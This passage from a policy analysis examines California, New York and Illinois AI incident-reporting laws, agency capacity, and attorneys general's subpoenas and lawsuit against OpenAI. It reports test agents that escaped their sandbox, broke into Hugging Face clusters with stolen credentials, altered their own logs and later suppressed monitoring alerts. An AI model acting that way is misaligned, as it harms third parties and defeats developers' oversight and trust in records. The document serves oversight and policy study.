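The only reports lawmakers will regularly receive are anonymized summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's yearly reports begin in January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

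This format suits a system that receives hundreds of reports. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the definition excludes most of what goes wrong at them, so Cal OES might receive one report a year or none. It can't aggregate a single incident, and almost any useful detail would identify the company, so a summary that protects the company's identity might reveal little more than that one incident was reported.

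The first California summary may also omit the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known AI incident of 2026, because the law requires information only about critical safety incidents and a Cal OES official has said OpenAI did not meet the threshold. By contrast, the New York and Illinois offices must include in their yearly reports whatever they consider relevant to frontier model safety and any changes they recommend to the law, so an official there could use a near miss to argue for a broader definition of a reportable incident.

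### Summaries of risk from internal use

Whether or not there has been an incident, large frontier developers must also send the states summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the normal interval as three months, but a company in California can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York and Illinois, the office must agree to a different schedule.

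Earlier versions of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests and restrict which officials can see them.

These summaries are the only regular information the states receive about models nobody outside the company has used. In principle, Cal OES could have learned from a summary in June that agents were getting around OpenAI's controls. But the company only has to summarize its risk assessment, not list what its models have done, and the team that saw the warning signs in May may never have told the people who write the assessments. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check whether any of OpenAI's mentioned the problem.

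### When a federal rule can replace the state report

Each law lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the state has approved the federal rule as a substitute. The federal rule must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule then violates state law.

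The substitute can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that chose to rely on it, until the company withdrew its declaration.

Under Illinois's clause, a federal rule can replace all of a developer's duties under the act, not only the duty to report, but the rule must also require independent audits. Illinois's agency "shall" designate one or more federal substitutes, whereas California and New York may choose whether to designate one. The agency will have difficulty complying while there is no federal reporting rule for frontier models.

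The clauses might help the states defend their laws against an administration that opposes them, because they show that the states would accept a federal system. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says it is unclear whether the option to defer to federal rules reduces the risk of a challenge.

The states could also end up with less information, because a federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so their offices could be responsible for enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports.

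## Whether the receiving agencies can assess a report

A three-sentence report can satisfy any of the three state laws, so the agency that receives it has to find out nearly everything else. For example, Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face intrusion include how strong the sandbox was, what OpenAI had prompted the models to do, and how the company detected the escape. The information required in a state report would not answer any of these questions.

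The public still has only partial answers. The weak point in the sandbox was the shared software server, but OpenAI has not released the agents' exact instructions, and its account of detection mostly covers missed warnings.

### What a competent assessment involves

An agency that wants to do more than file the report has six tasks. Most of them require information that only the developer has.

| Task | Skill | Information | Legal power |
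|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the event qualifies | Law, and enough knowledge of AI testing to recognise deception | The purpose of the test, the model's instructions, any signs of concealment | To ask questions and get answers |
| Judge how serious it is | Analysis of computer intrusions | What the model could reach, what it did there, whether copies are still running | To question victims as well as the developer |
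| Check the account against the logs | Computer forensics, and reading agent transcripts in bulk | Original logs and transcripts | To order the company to keep records, and to inspect them |
| Find the cause and the chance of recurrence | Machine learning research | How the company trained the model, earlier near misses, the model itself | To interview staff and test the model |
| Identify others at risk | Threat intelligence | The flaw the model used, and reports from other developers | To warn companies and share information with other governments |
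| Choose a response and confirm that it worked | Security engineering and safety testing | The repair plan, and results from repeating the test | To require a repair, or a halt until the company makes one |

Deciding whether an event qualifies under the state definition takes technical as well as legal judgment, because the exception for evaluations depends on what behavior a test was designed to elicit. A lawyer might accept the company's description of ExploitGym as a safety test, but someone who has run such tests would ask whether it was meant to measure deception or only hacking.

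To judge severity, an official has to consider both what the models did and what they could have done. The agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Whether they could have tampered with files that its users download depended on what the stolen credentials allowed. Hugging Face knew more about that than OpenAI did, so an agency that spoke only to OpenAI would have missed much of the evidence. The agency would also have needed to ask whether the danger was over, because OpenAI did not stop all use of the research model until four days after announcing the break-in.

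The logs were harder to check than those from an ordinary break-in because agents had altered some of the records, and an official with a short extract from OpenAI would have had little chance of noticing the changes. Evidence can also be lost unintentionally, as the message board was when OpenAI rebuilt its software server. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that the rules specify what data developers must preserve and calls for more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.

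The cause of an incident may be the hardest thing for an outside agency to establish. Correcting OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motives required people who understood how training rewards a model for finishing its task and could read the agents' reasoning at length. To estimate the chance of recurrence, an agency would ideally run the same model again in a repaired sandbox, but it can't do this with an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates or the law gives the agency access.

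An agency's warning to others can be useful long before anyone has established the cause of an incident. Anthropic found its own three intrusions by searching its logs after the Hugging Face news, and an agency that had learned of OpenAI's escape in May could have prompted such a search two months earlier. Some of those at risk have no connection with a frontier developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The paper argues for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. An agency that receives reports only from frontier developers will not learn about this kind of incident from those reports.

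OpenAI's first repair shows why someone has to check that a response worked. Agents were back on the internet within three days after the company rebuilt its server. An official who had asked on 6 July whether OpenAI had fixed the problem would probably have been told that it had. It would have been better to ask for proof that the same agents could no longer get out of the rebuilt environment. GovAI wants developers to be required to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they carry out those plans.

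### Two posts at Cal OES

Cal OES is a large agency with a very small AI reporting program. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give it $3 billion and 1,914 posts, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Two of those posts, and $618,000 a year, are for SB 53. The agenda, prepared for a March hearing, describes their purpose as setting up channels for incident reports and for confidential summaries of internal risk assessments. It does not mention assessing these submissions, although the law requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer. Committee staff recommended leaving the item open, so the final figures may differ.

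The same list includes three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations, though that program serves local governments across the state and SB 53 covers only a few companies. Two people could be enough if they had the right skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days of work before writing up. Two equally skilled officials could spend that much time on a case in about two weeks, and Cal OES may receive only one or two reports a year.

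The two officials would also lack advantages that the outside investigators had. The investigators specialized in how AI agents behave, and OpenAI gave them access to transcripts, most of which they read using AI. The budget proposal doesn't specify those skills for either Cal OES post.

Cal OES appears to have hired at least one person with relevant knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that Michael Chen contributed while at the University of Oxford and is now at Cal OES. They don't give his job title, but he has at least studied the law he may be helping to run. AI developers also hire such people. Another of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

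Cal OES can draw on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the reporting portal. The proposed budget included two more posts there to write a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, as a separate law requires. The people hired may know enough about AI to help with an incident report, but the funding falls from $717,000 in the first year to $463,000 in the second. In August the Governor of California (2026) said his recent steps on AI and cybersecurity included expanding the centre's role as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence.

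Some of the expertise will be in another department, the California Department of Technology. It asked for one manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, according to an April agenda from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). The request covers the department's yearly review of definitions and technical assessments of the risks that frontier models pose to Californians. The manager would be the department's main contact with Cal OES and the attorney general. Cal OES could ask the department for help with a report it couldn't understand, though the money for consultants may have run out by then.

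Keeping staff could be as difficult as hiring them, and a single resignation would halve a team of two. Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), submitted nine days before SB 53 took effect, identifies only one risk to the organisation, the loss of experienced staff. About 11 percent of the agency's workers were within five years of being able to retire. The agency also warned that disasters and vacancies could strain "already threatened workforce levels". The report does not mention AI, which suggests that the new duty was not among the agency's main worries at the time.

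### What Cal OES can make a developer do

SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand more information about an incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53*, lists what the office must and may do, and nothing on the list lets it require a developer to hand over logs, answer questions, preserve evidence or repair a fault.

Cal OES can still ask a company for information, and a company that wants good relations with its home state has reasons to help. But it has the least reason to answer when the answer would embarrass it or show that it should have reported earlier. The office could refer the matter to the attorney general, who can sue, but it would first need enough information to suspect something was wrong.

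The lack of power affects some tasks more than others. Cal OES can judge the severity of an event partly from what a victim tells it, and it can identify others at risk if it knows which flaw the model used. It can't check the account against original logs unless the developer provides them, and it can't confirm a repair inside a private sandbox. To answer Arnold and Llerena's questions, it would have to rely on OpenAI's account of how strong the sandbox was and what the models' instructions were. It might learn from Hugging Face, the victim, how the company detected the attack, but not why OpenAI missed it.

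Cal OES has not published how many incident reports it has received. Outsiders will still not know whether it has assessed a report in any depth unless its first yearly summary explains how the office reached its decisions.

### Why reports stopped going to the attorney general

Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have received and reviewed incident reports, sued companies that broke the law, and updated the definition of a large developer by regulation. Amendments on 5 September gave the reports to Cal OES and replaced the power to update the definition with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, while the attorney general kept the power to sue for penalties.

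No clear public explanation accompanied the change. The Assembly committee's September list of the main amendments omits the new recipient. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that reports would go to Cal OES, but because the change came so late, it also reproduces a statement from Wiener's office and a letter from supporters that still describe reports to the attorney general.

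There are at least two plausible reasons why the reports now go to Cal OES instead of the attorney general. The September amendments came partly from talks with the governor's administration, which may have wanted to receive the reports itself. Cal OES answers to the governor, while voters elect the attorney general separately. The administration may also have wanted an office that already handled confidential cyber incidents and couldn't fine anyone. Wei and Heim's work on other industries supports that choice in principle, because companies are more candid with a body that doesn't punish them. But Cal OES can send any report to the attorney general, so a cautious company will write every report as if a prosecutor might read it.

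The attorney general's department had estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for work that included reviewing and investigating incident reports, and said it could not absorb the cost. The estimate did not change when the bill was amended to send the reports to Cal OES. The governor's budget still proposed eight posts for the attorney general's department and two for Cal OES. The administration told Senate budget staff that the bill's cost analysis had left out Cal OES because the amendments came late, so legislators voted to give the office this work without an official estimate of the cost.

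Some of the attorney general's eight posts are for work that stayed with the department, such as enforcement. The division of labor is still odd, because Cal OES has to decide which reports deserve a closer look but has a smaller team than the attorney general's department, which receives the reports only if Cal OES sends them.

### New York's fee-funded office and Illinois's emergency agency

New York has assigned incident reports to a new office inside DFS, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Fees on developers will fund the office, so its budget should depend less than Cal OES's on a general fund that also has to pay for disasters. In principle, it could hire more specialists if incidents become more frequent. But the few companies paying the fees will have a strong interest in how much the office spends and on what.

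The office's power to make rules also gives it more control over what it receives. It could make a rule requiring every developer to answer Arnold and Llerena's questions, rather than rely on each company's goodwill. It is less certain whether the office could also require original logs or access to an unreleased model, and a developer might challenge a rule that did so.

The duty to report in New York begins on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet received any mandatory reports. There seems to be no public record of its staff size or of any technical hires. DFS has long supervised companies that are reluctant to disclose bad news. That experience should help it check a developer's account, but won't by itself help an examiner decide whether a model deceived its developer.

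Like Cal OES, the Illinois agency, IEMA-OHS, is an emergency office with a new duty to receive reports about AI. It also starts on 1 January 2027, and no staffing figure or cost estimate for the work seems to be public either. Illinois avoided one of California's problems by having developers send every report to the attorney general at the same time, so a lawyer sees the report even if the emergency agency doesn't recognise a possible violation. Illinois and New York require large developers to name a contact, which makes it easier to ask questions but doesn't guarantee a full answer.

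All three states may end up assessing the same short report, and each would need someone who understands AI agents.

### The AI Office's wider powers

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. It can demand documents, test models and order corrections. These powers suit the tasks that Cal OES is least able to do, which are checking logs, finding the cause of an incident and confirming a repair. The Code of Practice also requires companies that have signed it to send a root cause analysis, so the office has more than a short description to work from.

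The office has already sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews. One of its questions is whether models can break out of the environments companies run them in, which is close to Arnold and Llerena's question about the strength of the sandbox. A Cal OES official could ask OpenAI the same question, but SB 53 does not give the official the power to require an answer.

OpenAI's incident report is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave the July or the August explanation of why the agents acted as they did. The number of the office's staff who work on incident reports is also not public. The power to test a model is useful only if someone knows what to test for, and so far the public evidence shows that agencies have sent questions but not that they have reached conclusions.

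European law has gaps too. GovAI points out that it does not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The AI Office may therefore be able to understand what happened at one company while others continue to run the same risk.

| Agency | Staff for incident reports | Can it require more information? | Reports received so far |
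|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Two posts proposed; at least one contributor to the Carnegie report has joined the agency | No express power under SB 53 | Number not public |
| DFS office | No public figure found | It can make rules, which could require follow-up reports | None required until 2027 |
| IEMA-OHS | No public figure found | Large developers must name someone to answer questions | None required until 2027 |
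| AI Office | Not public for this work | Yes, including documents and access to models | At least one |

### Which reports to read first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count how California triages incident information, or decides what needs attention first, among the early choices that will "ground how California manages risks for years to come". In general, they advise trusting companies to design their own safety practices but giving public bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Applied to incident reports, this advice implies that an agency should not judge how urgent a case is from the company's description alone.

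Cal OES has very few incident reports and even fewer people able to assess them. Its more regular work will be reviewing summaries of developers' internal risk assessments. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each sent one every three months, the office would receive 16 a year from those companies alone. A summary that mentions agents repeatedly getting around a control might deserve attention before an incident report about an event that is already over.

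Agencies could sensibly sort reports by how quickly the information loses its value. On the first day, an official needs to know whether the model is still running, who else it could reach and whether the company has secured its logs. Answering these questions doesn't require a theory of the cause. If OpenAI had filed a report on 21 July, an official could have asked it to stop using the research model and to copy its records before repairing anything. Someone with the right expertise could have investigated later why the agents attacked, provided the evidence still existed.

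Cal OES should also be careful about treating reports from the public as less important, even though the law doesn't require it to review them. GovAI points out that the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and companies on both sides of the attacks. Many public reports will be mistaken or trivial, so Cal OES should screen them quickly, but it should still read them.

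Sorting reports will matter much more if California widens its definition. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and write recommendations on including "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting proposals would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An official deciding whether to shut down a model would have to judge severity within hours, and a mistake in either direction could do serious harm.

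### Whether an emergency office is the right home

The first argument for Cal OES is speed. It coordinates the state's response to disasters and, unlike a consumer protection lawyer in the attorney general's department, is used to getting urgent messages at any hour and passing them to the right people. It would be the natural place to call if a model were attacking a hospital network at three in the morning.

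SB 53 makes little use of this strength, because a developer can send its urgent notice to another authority instead. Cal OES might hear about the hospital attack from the hospital long before the developer reported it. The argument would be stronger if the law required urgent notices to go to Cal OES as well.

The cybersecurity centre is a better reason to choose the office. State law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes it the centre's main job to prevent cyberattacks that could harm the state's economy, its critical infrastructure or public and private computer networks, and to limit the damage from those that happen. It already coordinates information among state, local and federal agencies, tribal governments, utilities and universities. Few state offices could do better at identifying others at risk. Staff who understand intrusions could also have judged how serious the Hugging Face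 break-in was, since the agents used stolen credentials and software flaws much as human hackers do.

But cyber expertise doesn't cover everything an AI incident raises. An intrusion analyst can explain how the agents moved from one server to another, but it takes someone who studies how models learn to explain why they attacked at all, or to judge whether the next version of the model is likely to do the same. The centre's usual approach might even mislead it, because after most break-ins the priority is to remove the intruder and fix the weakness it used. OpenAI did that in early July, and the agents got out again within days.

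The centre also has the advantage of secure handling, since it already runs the confidential portal and is used to keeping unpatched flaws secret. But that secrecy could make a small team more isolated. If only two people can read a summary and both miss a warning in it, nobody else can catch it.

Cal OES's record on another technical project gives some reason for caution. The agency expected to finish moving the state's emergency call system to new technology by 2022. It paused the work in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. Senate budget staff found that its earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". A different division of Cal OES runs that project, and replacing an emergency call system has little in common with reading agent transcripts. But legislators will depend on Cal OES's anonymized summaries to learn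 about AI incidents, and they will be even less able to check those than they were to check the updates on the call system.

Sending reports back to the attorney general would not solve the shortage of machine learning expertise, and it might make companies less candid. Cal OES is a reasonable place to receive reports and warn others, but it is poorly equipped to establish what a model did and why, mainly because it lacks specialists and can't require a developer to produce logs. New York's office has a better chance of getting both specialists and logs because it has its own funding and can write rules, but it has yet to receive a mandatory report. California could keep the reports at Cal OES and give the agency its own funding and the power to write rules. Until then, the state may depend on two people there to assess an escaped model, and the agency has warned that disasters could strain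 its workforce.

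## What attorneys general can do when no report is filed

Cal OES can only ask a developer for more information about an incident, but a state attorney general can demand it. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California, New York and Illinois.

Under the new AI laws in all three states, only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report an incident. In Illinois, the attorney general's office also receives the reports. Both roles depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, so if OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion, California's attorney general can't penalize it for not reporting.

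Attorneys general have older powers without this limit. Since August 2026, they have used those powers to ask OpenAI many of the questions that a state incident report would not have answered.

### Consumer law, nuisance and subpoenas

Every state bans deceptive business practices in some form. California's Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An unlawful practice can be one that breaks another law. A fraudulent practice is one likely to mislead the public, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone lost money because of it. Unfairness is the vaguest of the three, and California judges have long disagreed about how to test for it.

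Under these laws, a state can sue a company over misleading statements about its test environment. Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests dangerous models in a secure, constantly monitored sandbox, while its staff know that agents keep getting out. The state wouldn't have to prove that anyone died or that a model deceived its developer, only that the assurance was false. But the developer would be liable for the assurance, not the unsafe testing, so it could protect itself by promising less. SB 53 partly prevents that by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

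A public nuisance claim addresses the danger itself. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. California courts have used public nuisance law to make former paint manufacturers pay for cleaning up lead paint in homes, but a company's private experiments are a less familiar target for such claims.

Before deciding whether to sue, an attorney general can also issue an investigative subpoena, which orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions. If the company refuses, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

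States already had experience investigating and suing OpenAI. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed it over ChatGPT, asking about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Florida Attorney General sued that month under the state's consumer protection law. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that at least eight states were suing over the chatbot by November. Those cases are about what a product told its users, so a lawyer can read much of the evidence without help. Evidence of what agents did inside a company's network during the Hugging Face intrusion is much harder to interpret.

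### California's agreement with OpenAI

California has additional authority over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general supervises charities and their assets. Attorney General Rob Bonta allowed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring after the company signed an agreement with him. The agreement is binding and includes security commitments, such as an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a short summary of reporting by Politico.

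The committee can tell OpenAI to hold back a release, a power that SB 53 gives no official. But the research model that did most of the damage in July was never released, so this power would not have stopped it. The committee also depends on what OpenAI's staff tell it. The leaders who handled the July server outage did not know about the agents' message board, and the committee may not have known either.

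Based on the agreement, Bonta could ask whether the committee reviewed the research model before the hacking tests, and whether anyone told the committee about the sightings in May. Written commitments may also be easier to enforce than a broad duty not to endanger the public. Economic Security California, an advocacy group, wants him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to check whether the nonprofit's governance provides independent oversight. California has no such agreement with Google or xAI, so enforcing this one can't replace a general reporting rule.

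### The letter from 15 states

The first formal step came from states with no AI incident reporting law. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All 15 were Republicans, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. If the intrusion had been reportable in California and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the company would still have had a day left to file when the letter was sent.

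The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material but did not ask it to hand any over. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out complex attacks until it could show it could run them safely.

Preserving evidence is the right first request, because a court can penalize a company that destroys records after such a warning. The request came about a month too late to save the message board, which OpenAI had wiped when it rebuilt its software server in early July. Some of the lost messages may survive in the transcripts of agents that read them.

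The request to stop testing is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability won't know what it is about to release. But the states objected only to tests that OpenAI couldn't show were under control, and agents had escaped again within three days of OpenAI's last repair.

The letter also shows how little the states knew. Bird and her colleagues relied on news reports and posts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and they repeated the early explanation that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues corrected that explanation three weeks later.

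### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama went further on 20 August and ordered OpenAI to produce documents by 14 September. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, said he wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and whether it posed a continuing risk to residents (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

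None of the 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out. OpenAI could therefore argue that Alabama's consumer law does not cover a test that took place elsewhere and harmed another company. The subpoena states no penalty for ignoring it, so Marshall would have had to go to court if OpenAI refused.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, and a list of every network, account, credential and device involved. This wording is broad enough to cover almost everything, but no request names the agents' transcripts, the server logs or the sandbox configuration, which an engineer would ask for first.

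| Evidence an engineer would want | Letter from 15 states: preserve it? | Alabama subpoena: produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the agents left for one another | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |
| Agents' transcripts and command logs | Only under general wording | Only under general wording |
| Design of the sandbox and software server | Only under general wording | Partly: OpenAI must describe its safety measures and list the systems involved |
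| The agents' instructions | Yes, as material about the hacking tests | Yes, as material about the hacking tests |
| How OpenAI trained the research model | Yes, as material about the unreleased model | Yes, as material about the unreleased model |
| Alerts and decisions before July | Yes, if they concern an earlier intrusion | Yes, if they concern another intrusion |
| A chance to run the model again in a repaired sandbox | No | No |

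A generally worded request still has legal force, so OpenAI could not withhold a log just because Alabama failed to name it. But a request for everything doesn't specify what the company should send first or how to send it. Because the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, an engineer would ask for the complete records of the coordinating agents, a random sample of the other agents' records, and an independent copy of the network logs to check those records against.

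Alabama's instructions on format suit an investigation of emails. OpenAI must turn most documents into images of letter-size pages, with separate text files, and deliver them on discs or a hard drive. It must also include details such as an email's blind-copy recipients and the time of a calendar reminder. Agent logs would be searchable in this form, but an analyst would have to rebuild the links between each command, the agent that gave it and the computer that ran it. An exception requires OpenAI to supply databases in their original format, with instructions for reading them. If Alabama had an engineer, the engineer would insist that OpenAI supply all the logs under this exception.

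Alabama's request for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model is almost certainly broader than the state intended. Taken literally, it would include the model weights, and Alabama would then have to guard one of OpenAI's most dangerous files. It would be safer to have an expert test the model on OpenAI's premises, but a demand for documents doesn't provide for that.

Two standard clauses fit this case well. The first requires OpenAI to say who destroyed any document that no longer exists, when and why, so the company would have to explain how the message board came to be wiped. The second, meant to catch dishonest people, requires an employee to swear that the documents are authentic and that nobody has falsified or altered them. Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified some of their own logs, so no careful employee could sign that statement without telling the state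 which records the agents had changed and that this evidence is unreliable.

OpenAI had told reporters it would share a technical report with the authorities once it finished its review, and it published one two days after Marshall announced the subpoena. There seems to be no public account of what else it gave Alabama.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta announced his investigation in early September and said that his office had been involved with the incident "since the start". He served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is reportedly also making an inquiry.

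On 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and ran them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's lawyers reject the idea of a rogue AI and call the attack foreseeable. This serves a legal purpose because it lets them attribute the intrusion to the company's decisions without arguing about the models' intentions.

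A complaint sets out what the state hopes to prove, and no court has ruled on any of it. Some of the facts already have support outside the lawsuit:

| What the state alleges | Other evidence and OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed warnings before the attack | OpenAI has acknowledged sightings in May and a decision in June to let the test continue |
| Oversight of the tests was inadequate | OpenAI has acknowledged that it wasn't using its software for reading the models' reasoning |
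| OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading | Disputed; the answer depends on what it promised and what its staff knew |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to investigators |
| OpenAI withheld details of those incidents | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI put growth ahead of safety | A claim about the company's culture, which internal records could support or undermine |

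Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of at least 80 incidents. If those figures are right, a single state investigation uncovered dozens of incidents that outsiders had missed.

The count also needs a clearer definition. Bonta told reporters that the 80 incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). In the opening pages of the complaint, his lawyers mention only that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole a password could both fit Bonta's description, so details of the incidents are needed to tell how many were serious.

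The state says it didn't get those details. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These contained only general descriptions of selected incidents. If that is accurate, investigators had received very little that an engineer could use to find out why the agents escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

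OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new system for detecting when agents depart from the company's instructions. In the statement Boone quotes, Pusateri doesn't address the figure of 80 or the allegation that the answers to the subpoenas were thin.

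Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Johnson notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A judge might hesitate to call OpenAI's practices unfair if its competitors do much the same. But a common practice can still be dangerous, and its being common is no defence if OpenAI told the public that its tests were better controlled than they were.

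### Whether the lawsuit relies on SB 53

The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, but not SB 53. In its opening summary of the case, the state doesn't accuse OpenAI of failing to report a critical safety incident. A breach of SB 53 could still be one of the "unlawful" practices the state sets out to prove, but its central accusation is that OpenAI endangered and misled the public.

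Bonta would have had difficulty proving that OpenAI should have reported the intrusion. OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted the Cal OES official who said the event did not meet the threshold, and the state would also have had to show that the agents' deception indicated a higher catastrophic risk. Consumer law lets Bonta put the same facts before a judge without settling that question, so a victory might leave the meaning of the reporting rule as uncertain as before.

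SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, whether or not there has been a reportable incident. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could lead to such a claim if those policies were part of its framework. In February, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was complying, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

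A more recent event may fit the reporting rule better than the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Boone, the complaint mentions that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, and the deception would be aimed at monitoring itself. OpenAI would still have to consider whether the deception showed an increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether the company also filed a report with Cal OES.

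### What a court could order

The penalties may be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as one violation. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both defendants liable for each, the total would be at most $400,000, less than the maximum for a single failure to report under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

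The state also wants restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. The state may struggle to show what OpenAI's customers lost in the July intrusion. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and the five datasets that the agents accessed belonged to Hugging Face's customers.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the money. The judge could forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests on any network that can reach the internet, or require someone outside the company to check the sandbox first. The order would have to be precise enough to enforce. A requirement for "adequate safeguards" would be too vague, but an order to isolate a particular server might be out of date within months. OpenAI says it is already isolating its test environments further, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, so it may argue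 that no danger remains. The state would need technical evidence to show otherwise.

The lawsuit also gives Bonta better ways to get that evidence. His lawyers can question employees under oath and ask a judge to punish a refusal to produce records. California's procedural rules allow each side to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronic records. The state might use these rules to ask for a supervised test of the research model, although OpenAI would surely object on security grounds and a judge might agree.

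Private groups have a weaker position under the same law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to police in Philadelphia. They rely on news stories for these events, whereas Bonta could demand an account from the company before suing. Private plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties.

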